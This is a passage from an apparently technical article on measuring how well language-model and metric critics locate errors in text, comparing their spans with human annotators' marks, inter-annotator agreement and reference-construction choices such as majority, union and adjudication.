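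In other studies, people marked things other than errors. In *CuRIAM* (2023), annotators marked passages of US Supreme Court opinions that discuss language itself, such as definitions. In *From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA* (2024), three people marked the answers to 50 questions in English passages. The table also includes a dataset of propaganda techniques in news articles. *LLMs as Span Annotators* quotes the agreement between that dataset's expert annotators before they reconciled their marks.

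| What people marked | Gamma |
|---|---|
| Propaganda techniques (18 categories) | 0.31 |
| Errors in text generated from data | 0.40 |
| Discussion of language in court opinions | 0.67 |
| Phrases that contradict or affirm a claim | 0.67–0.86 |
| Answers to given questions | 0.81 |

Agreement seems to be higher when annotators know what they are looking for. Annotators given a question know which fact to find, whereas those looking for errors have to compare every claim with the source and decide which faults matter. The comparison is rough because the studies use different categories and text lengths, and may use different gamma settings. None of the figures measures agreement on errors in essays or advice, so they don't show how much people would agree on the reference spans for a general reward model.

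### Why people mark different spans

Some people mark more text than others. *MockConf* (2025) is a collection of speeches from simulated conferences, with interpretations by students. Its annotators divided the speeches and interpretations into spans and linked the corresponding passages. One annotator's spans were nearly twice as long as those of the others, while two annotators tended to mark much shorter ones. One person might also mark a paraphrase as a single span where another would divide it into several. When two people annotated the same recording, only 24 percent of the links were identical, even ignoring their labels.

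Annotators face the same choices when they mark error spans. For the wrong date in the bridge sentence, they could mark "1932", "in 1932" or the whole claim about the opening. *LLMs as Span Annotators* instructed annotators of the generated texts to mark the whole fact instead of a single word, while Kocmi and colleagues accepted a rough area. A person used to one convention could easily apply it in a project that uses the other.

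People also have different standards for what counts as an error. Kocmi and colleagues ran ESA twice on the same translations, once with bilingual speakers and once with professional translators from another company. The bilingual speakers marked 0.45 errors per segment and the translators marked 1.00. Both groups used the same guidelines and interface, so the difference probably comes from the annotators. The translators may have noticed more errors or objected to phrases that the bilingual speakers found acceptable.

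Other disagreements arise because annotators miss obvious errors. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. In their example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ends with "squirrels tense". Annotators marked the random words in 76 percent of cases when using MQM and 56 percent when using ESA. ESA annotators could lower the overall score without marking anything, which may explain part of the difference.

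*LLMs as Span Annotators* examines 108 annotations made by paid online workers and judges only 45 percent to be correct. Another 16 percent had the wrong category, 29 percent were incorrect, and the rest were partly correct or impossible to decide. Each annotation had only one reviewer, although the research team discussed unclear cases, so these judgments are also uncertain. But if nearly a third of the annotations are wrong, reasonable differences of opinion can't fully explain low agreement.

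A single annotator can also be inconsistent. *CuRIAM* describes an annotator who left the words "word" and "read" unmarked in one court opinion after marking them in others. Comparing two people's annotations of that opinion would make the omission look like a difference in interpretation, but the annotator's work on the other opinions suggests an oversight.

### Attempts to raise agreement

Kocmi and colleagues provide the best evidence about simplifying the task. They compared ESA with the more complicated MQM. When the same people repeated the task after two months, they again marked an error in 69.6 percent of the relevant segments with ESA and 61.9 percent with MQM. Between different groups, the figures were 66.6 percent with ESA and 40.1 percent with MQM. The first comparison is fairer, because the second took its MQM figure from the older WMT campaign, which used different software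 and a different document order. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that MQM annotators skipped minor errors to save time.

Training and clearer guidelines probably help as well, but few studies measure agreement before and after. The annotators in *Pushback in a Haystack* practiced with a draft codebook and discussed their disagreements before they settled the definitions. Their span F1 afterwards ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. Without a score from before the practice, it is unclear how much the training helped, and the phrases may have been easy to recognize anyway.

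The evidence for language models is more direct. *LLMs as Span Annotators* reports that removing the detailed guidelines from the prompt lowered Llama 3.3's F1 against human marks from 0.20 to 0.11, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. People may need less explanation than these models, so the size of the effect could be different for them.

Selecting annotators is another option. For the same study, 230 online workers took a qualification test, and the 50 who scored an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' own marks could continue. This threshold was higher than the researchers' average agreement with each other on the full set of 12 outputs. The workers whose annotations were only 45 percent correct had all passed this test. Unselected workers might have done worse, but the study didn't include any for comparison.

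Researchers can remove disagreement about boundaries by marking the units in advance and asking people only to label them, but people can still disagree about the labels. *The GDN-CC Dataset* reports a kappa of only 0.54 for the classification of argument units, assessed separately from their boundaries. Fixed units also restrict what people can report. If the only units marked in the bridge sentence are "1932" and "entirely by tolls", an annotator cannot mark "paid".

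Showing people another annotator's marks is riskier, because they may copy them. For the four languages other than English, the annotators in *Pushback in a Haystack* first looked at labels and reasons that the lead annotator had written for an English translation. They then added, removed or changed labels in the original text.

| Language | Started from the lead annotator's labels | Span F1 | Gamma |
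|---|---|---|---|
| English | apparently not | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| German | yes | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Chinese | yes | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | yes | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Yoruba | yes | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Agreement was clearly higher than in English for three of the four languages, as it would be if annotators copied the suggested labels. The German result fits that explanation less well, and both German annotators rejected some suggestions, such as praise for the translation of "vivid". The responses and annotators also differed between languages, so this isn't a controlled test. In the CriticGPT study, contractors who started from the critic's review seldom added their own comments, which suggests that people are more likely to correct what they see than to look for what is missing.

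Researchers could measure copying by withholding the suggestions for a random half of the outputs. Higher agreement on the half with suggestions would show that they had an effect, but this could be because people copied them or because they helped people find real errors. Adding a few deliberately wrong suggestions would help to tell these apart, since two people both keeping a wrong mark would suggest copying. If a project includes a review by a second annotator, the human–human score should come from the marks each person made before the review.

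## What a localization score can show when people disagree

Suppose two people annotate the same texts and each marks an average of ten errors per text. They share six of these errors, and the shared pairs receive an average MPP credit of 0.7 because the boundaries differ. Precision and recall are both 6 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.42, so F1 is 0.42. If they shared an average of only 4.2 errors per text but marked identical boundaries, F1 would also be 0.42, so a critic's score of 0.42 could reflect either pattern of disagreement.

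### Separating missed errors from loose boundaries

MPP multiplies the two parts together, so researchers can also report them separately. If *m* flags match among *n*<sub>f</sub> flags and *n*<sub>r</sub> reference spans, then

$$P = \frac{m}{n_f} \times c_f, \qquad R = \frac{m}{n_r} \times c_r$$

Here *c*<sub>f</sub> is the average share of a matched flag that lies inside its reference span, and *c*<sub>r</sub> is the average share of a matched reference span that the flag covers. The fractions with *m* measure detection, and the two averages measure how well the boundaries match. A low *c*<sub>f</sub> means that the flags are too long, and a low *c*<sub>r</sub> means that they are too short. Very long flags can inflate *m*, but they also lower *c*<sub>f</sub>.

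| | People who share 6 of 10 errors | People who share 4.2 of 10 errors | A critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (precision and recall) | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Average boundary credit | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| MPP F1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

This critic scores as well as annotators who agree on six in ten errors, but it finds fewer errors and makes up the difference by marking error boundaries more accurately. It therefore can't replace a second annotator when the goal is to catch mistakes before publication.

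*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* gives enough detail to separate detection errors from boundary errors for one version of its system for Arabic translations, in which GPT-5.5 proposed error spans and a smaller model widened some of them. The system produced 3,241 flags for 2,240 reference spans, and 1,468 pairs overlapped. Detection precision was therefore 45 percent, recall 66 percent and F1 54 percent. The MPP F1 was 47 percent, so perfect boundaries would have added only about 7 points. False alarms and missed errors account for the other 46 points between the MPP F1 and a perfect score. These figures are approximate because the two F1 scores may rest on slightly different pairings of flags and reference spans.

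Boundaries mattered more in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, which tested models on inserted translation errors. Mistral-Large marked 42 percent of the accuracy errors with exactly the right boundaries. When flags could extend up to three tokens past the error on each side, its recall rose to 71 percent, so half of its apparent misses were flags that were too wide. GPT-4o-mini's recall rose from 23 to 55 percent. The looser rule still rejects flags shorter than the error, so both models may have located more errors than these figures show.

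### Why the human–human score is not a ceiling

A critic can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Suppose each annotator marks ten errors, six that everyone marks and four that nobody else marks. Two annotators share six of their ten errors, so the human–human F1 is 0.60. A critic that flags only the six shared errors has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.60 against any annotator, so its F1 is 0.75.

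A critic can also exceed the human–human score by being more thorough. Suppose a text contains ten errors and each annotator notices six of them at random. Two annotators will have 3.6 errors in common on average, for an F1 of 0.60. Against either annotator, a critic that flags all ten has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.75. The critic that flags only obvious errors has the same F1, so precision and recall are needed to tell the two apart.

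A critic can also beat the human–human score by learning one annotator's habits. If the person who supplied the reference tends to mark whole clauses, a critic trained on that person's earlier work may do the same. A second annotator who marks single words would lose credit even after noticing the same errors. The critic's advantage should shrink when the second annotator's marks serve as the reference, so it's worth scoring critics against each annotator separately.

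The human–human score is still a useful benchmark, because it shows how well another person would do on the same test. But the significance of reaching it depends on how accurate the human annotators are. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 mostly reached or exceeded the agreement between two people on texts generated from data. The paid workers who annotated these texts made many mistakes, so matching their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

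### Critics and people on the same translations

Perrella and colleagues also scored four critics on the translations that three people had annotated, against the same reference they used for the human scores. The table gives the MPP F1 in percent for the two strongest critics.

| Translations | Two human annotations | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235b |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 41.3 and 43.6 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
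| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | 40.0 | 39.8 |

The best critic scores 10 points below the lower human score on the first German set and 4 points below it on the second. On each of the two sets involving Chinese, it scores between the two human scores.

Similar critic scores can mean different things depending on how well people score on the same translations. On English–Chinese, the best critic has an F1 of about 30 percent and people score 27 to 30 percent, so the critic is about as close to the reference as another annotator. On English–German from 2022, the best critic has an F1 of about 31 percent but people score more than 41 percent, so the critic is much further from the reference than another annotator.

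Annotations with similar F1 scores can differ in precision and recall. On Chinese–English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 48.8 percent, higher than either human annotation, but its recall of 33.9 percent was about 6 points lower than theirs. It flagged less text than people did, and a larger share of what it flagged matched the reference. Qwen3's precision and recall were both within 0.1 points of one human annotation's, but Qwen3 and the human annotators may still have found different errors.

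The results support the claim that these critics agreed less with professional annotators on German than the annotators agreed with each other. For the sets involving Chinese, they support only a claim of rough parity on this score. Taking the best of four critics on each set favors the critics, and without confidence intervals we can't tell whether a lead of 0.2 points is due to chance. The human annotations were also public before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, so some could have been in its training data. But all four critics date from 2025, and newer models may do better on German.

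A further check is to use each of the three annotations as the reference in turn. If a critic scores as well as people only when one annotation is the reference, it may have matched that annotator's habits.

Perrella and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research on the same annotations, in which automatic systems consistently matched or beat people at scoring overall translation quality. They suggest that a test of error location can separate critics and people more finely because a false alarm can't offset a missed error. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

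### Errors missing from the reference

Reviewing a critic's unmatched flags can change its precision a lot. If 5 of 20 flags match and reviewers find that 6 of the other 15 mark real errors, precision rises from 0.25 to 11 / 20 = 0.55.

Incomplete references can change the ranking of critics if they reduce some critics' precision by a larger proportion than others'. Suppose another critic also makes 20 flags, of which 8 match, but reviewers accept only 1 of the remaining 12. Its precision rises from 0.40 to 0.45. This critic ranked above the first one before the review but ranks below it afterward, because the annotators had marked the kinds of errors it finds and overlooked more of those that the first critic finds. Researchers should review the unmatched flags of every critic they compare.

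Reviewing a random sample of the unmatched flags is usually enough to estimate precision. Suppose 250 of 1,000 flags match, and reviewers accept 40 of 100 drawn at random from the other 750. The estimated precision is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.62. This interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* reports a review of this kind. The researchers examined 216 annotations by six language models without knowing which model had produced each one. Half were from texts generated from data, and half were from news articles that the models had searched for propaganda. The researchers judged 49.5 percent of the annotations correct and another 9.2 percent partially correct. However, the correct annotations had a character overlap of only 51 percent with human marks, and 24 percent if the category also had to match.

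So a model could mark a real error and still lose much of the credit. Some of the missing overlap probably comes from errors that people hadn't marked, and some from differences in span length. The researchers sampled the same number of annotations from each category, so rare categories counted as much as common ones, and the 49.5 percent isn't an estimate of any model's precision. Each annotation also had only one reviewer.

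Wrong marks in the reference distort recall. If 3 of 10 reference spans cover correct text and the critic found 4 of the other 7, its measured recall is 0.40. Removing the wrong marks raises it to 4 / 7 ≈ 0.57. Reviewers can't find this problem by examining only the critic's flags, so they should also check a sample of the reference spans.

There may also be errors that neither the critic nor the annotators marked. Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a rough idea of how many. If two people mark *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> errors and share *m*, the estimated total is

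$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For the annotators who marked ten errors each and shared six, the formula estimates a total of 10 × 10 / 6 ≈ 16.7 errors. Together they marked 14 different errors, so about 2.7 remain unmarked. The formula assumes that every mark is a real error and that one person's chance of noticing an error doesn't depend on whether the other noticed it. In practice, both people tend to notice the obvious errors, which makes the estimate too low. False marks, which people seldom share, make it too high.

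### Lower precision on ESA data

The critics submitted to WMT 2025 had lower precision on the ESA data than on the MQM data (10 against 22 percent), but higher average recall (21 against 17 percent). Incomplete references may explain part of the difference in precision.

We would expect this if ESA annotators marked fewer of the actual errors. Suppose 22 of a critic's 100 flags match an MQM reference. If ESA annotators had left half of those 22 errors unmarked, only 11 flags would match and precision would halve. Recall might not fall, and it could rise if the annotators mainly skipped errors that the critic also tended to miss.

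However, language is a serious confounder, because the MQM data covers English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese while the ESA data covers other pairs. The critics may raise more false alarms in those languages, or the translations may contain fewer errors.

The trial by Kocmi and colleagues avoids this problem because it compared annotations of the same English–German translations. If we treat the earlier WMT annotations as a critic's output and the ESA marks as the reference, recall is about 93 percent and precision is about 29 percent. A sparse reference can therefore make even human annotators look imprecise. To find out how much of the gap at WMT 2025 has the same cause, researchers would have to annotate one set of translations with both protocols and score the same critics against each set of annotations.

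### xCOMET and GPT-5.2 against human spans

xCOMET is an extreme case of a critic that flags more than people do. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, compared xCOMET-XL's flags with human marks on translations from WMT 2025. The critic flagged an average of 6.77 spans per paragraph, while a single round of human annotation marked 0.72. On some translations into Chinese or Japanese, the critic made around 40 times as many marks as people did.

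With one-to-one matching, these averages limit xCOMET's precision to 0.72 / 6.77 ≈ 11 percent, even if it found every error the annotators marked. For its true precision to be 50 percent, each paragraph would have to contain about 3.4 real errors. The annotators would then have overlooked nearly four errors for each one they marked.

Kanojia and colleagues didn't review the extra flags individually, but they checked whether translations with more flags had lower ESA scores. The correlation with ESA scores was only −0.14 for the number of xCOMET flags, compared with −0.69 for the number of human marks. If most of the extra flags were real errors, the xCOMET correlation would probably be stronger. The comparison favors the human marks, though, because under ESA the same annotator marks the errors and gives the score.

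xCOMET flagged heavily but still missed serious errors. Kanojia and colleagues found that it could leave a fluent translation in the wrong language unflagged. Their automatic selection process sometimes chose Russian text when the task called for Kazakh, and such text helped keep the number of flags low.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* compares a larger version, xCOMET-XXL, with four language models, using human marks on 225 segments from translated benchmarks as the reference. In the middle columns, two spans match if their overlap covers at least 80 percent of the shorter one.

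| Critic | Span recall | Span F1 | Character-overlap F1 | 95% interval for character-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.437–0.529 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.223–0.301 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.235–0.317 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.163–0.261 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.104–0.183 |

Recall and F1 together imply a precision of roughly 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.25 for xCOMET. Errors missing from the reference could explain some of xCOMET's low precision, since it marks more spans than the other critics. They would explain the difference in recall less convincingly, because xCOMET also found fewer of the errors that the annotators did mark.

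GPT-5.2's span F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across nine languages. Each language had only one annotator and 25 segments, so this range could reflect the critic's ability, the annotators' habits or chance. There is no human–human score for comparison.

Some of the disagreement concerns what counts as a translation error. In one benchmark question, the English source has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeats the mistake as "terrestrische Pflanzen". An annotator could mark the phrase because it is wrong or leave it because the translation matches the source. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to find such problems in the source texts. About 8 percent of the human spans overlapped text affected by them, compared with 6 percent of GPT-5.2's own flags and 14 percent of Mistral-Large's. Clear instructions on how to treat source errors would remove this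 kind of disagreement before scoring.

### Combining several people's marks

Researchers who have several annotations of each text can combine them in different ways, and the choice can decide which critic wins. Suppose three people mark the bridge sentence:

| Annotator | Marked spans |
|---|---|
| 1 | "1932", "entirely by tolls" |
| 2 | "in 1932", "paid", "entirely" |
| 3 | "1932", "entirely" |

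A cautious critic flags "1932" and "entirely". A broad critic flags "in 1932", "paid" and "entirely by tolls". These are their F1 scores, using MPP for every row except the graded labels:

| Reference | Cautious critic | Broad critic |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: text that at least two people marked | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Union: text that anyone marked | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Three references, average score | 0.84 | 0.70 |
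| Three references, best score | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Graded labels, character overlap | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Adjudication that accepts "paid" | 0.80 | 0.81 |

A majority reference keeps only the spans that more than half of the annotators marked, on the assumption that other marks are mistakes or matters of taste. This removes careless marks, but it also removes errors that are difficult to notice. If each of ten independent annotators has a 30 percent chance of noticing a subtle error, the chance that more than half of them mark it is only about 5 percent. A critic that correctly marks an error missing from the reference would lose precision.

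The **union** counts every mark as correct. It keeps the subtle errors, but it also includes everyone's false marks and uses the widest boundaries. It can only grow as more people annotate the text, so a score against three people's union isn't comparable with a score against ten people's.

Scoring a critic against each annotator's marks separately preserves the original spans, but it assumes that each annotator's marks are a reasonable reference. The average score shows how well the critic agrees with a typical annotator. The best score is high if the critic agrees closely with any one annotator, and it tends to rise with the number of annotators. If human annotators are the benchmark, each must be scored against the same number of references as the critic, and none of those references can be the annotator's own marks.

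**Graded labels** give each character a weight *w* equal to the share of people who marked it. Precision is the average weight of the flagged characters, and recall is the share of the total weight that the flags cover. In this example, each character in "1932" and "entirely" has a weight of 1, and each disputed character, including those in "paid", has a weight of 1/3. The cautious critic's precision is 12 / 12 and its recall is 12 / 17.3.

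Graded labels preserve disagreement, but no critic can reach an F1 of 1 when people disagree. Readers also can't tell from the labels why a weight is low. Only a third of annotators might mark a passage because the error is hard to see, because it is trivial, or because they misunderstood the text. With three annotators, the weights are also very coarse.

In **adjudication**, another person examines the conflicting marks and decides which to keep. In the table, the adjudicator accepts "1932", "paid" and "entirely", and the broad critic wins by 0.01. If the adjudicator had rejected "paid", the reference would have matched the majority, and the cautious critic would have won by 0.48.

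Adjudication makes most sense when evidence can settle the dispute, such as whether a bridge opened in 1932 or 1934. It is less helpful for style, where it may only replace the three annotators' opinions with the adjudicator's. An adjudicator who sees only the annotators' marks also can't catch an error that all of them missed. Showing the adjudicator the critics' unmatched flags as well, without revealing where each mark came from, would address this.

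Agreement between critics is a poor substitute for such a review. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* tested whether agreement between models could distinguish proposed spans that matched the reference from those that didn't. Agreement scored 0.70 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the developers considered this too weak for filtering spans on its own. The test also counted any real error missing from the reference as spurious.

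There is little evidence on whether real rankings of critics stay the same when the reference changes. Belikova and Rykov scored held-out people, not competing critics, against their majority and union references, so how the choice of reference affects a ranking of critics remains unknown. It therefore seems best to keep each annotator's marks separate and check whether the ranking holds against each set. Researchers can then adjudicate factual disputes to estimate accuracy separately.

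### Claims that a score can support

The easiest claim to defend is that one critic scored much higher than another on the same texts. GPT-5.2's character-overlap F1 was 0.48 and xCOMET-XXL's was 0.26, with confidence intervals that are far apart. GPT-5.2 also had higher recall and span F1. Even without a second annotator, this is good evidence that GPT-5.2's flags were closer than xCOMET-XXL's to those annotators' marks.

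A small difference in scores is harder to interpret because an incomplete reference can shrink the true difference. If annotators mark 45 percent of the real errors and two critics have true precisions of 0.60 and 0.50, their measured precisions will be about 0.27 and 0.23. The 10-point gap shrinks to 4 or 5 points. Similar scores on such a reference therefore don't establish that two critics are equally good.

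To support a claim about rankings, the order must hold under different matching rules and, where possible, with different annotators. GPT-5.2 ranked first under both rules in the table, so its position doesn't depend on which one is used. xCOMET-XXL ranked above Mistral-Large on span F1 but below it on character overlap, where their intervals also overlapped, so the data doesn't show that either is better.

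Claims about absolute accuracy require the most additional evidence. An F1 of 0.31 doesn't mean that a critic found 31 percent of the errors, and xCOMET-XL's limit of 11 percent doesn't mean that 89 percent of its flags were wrong. A high score can be just as misleading. On the development data in *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026*, a program that marked the whole of every translation as an error of the most common category, without analyzing the text, had an official score of 0.37, compared with 0.26 for the organizers' baseline model. The program's exact-match F1 was only 0.05.

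Researchers can say what share of a critic's flags are correct only if they review the flags that match no annotated error. To say what share of all errors it finds, they also need to estimate how many errors the annotators missed. To claim that it performs as well as a person, they need to score people against the same reference and report detection and boundary scores separately.
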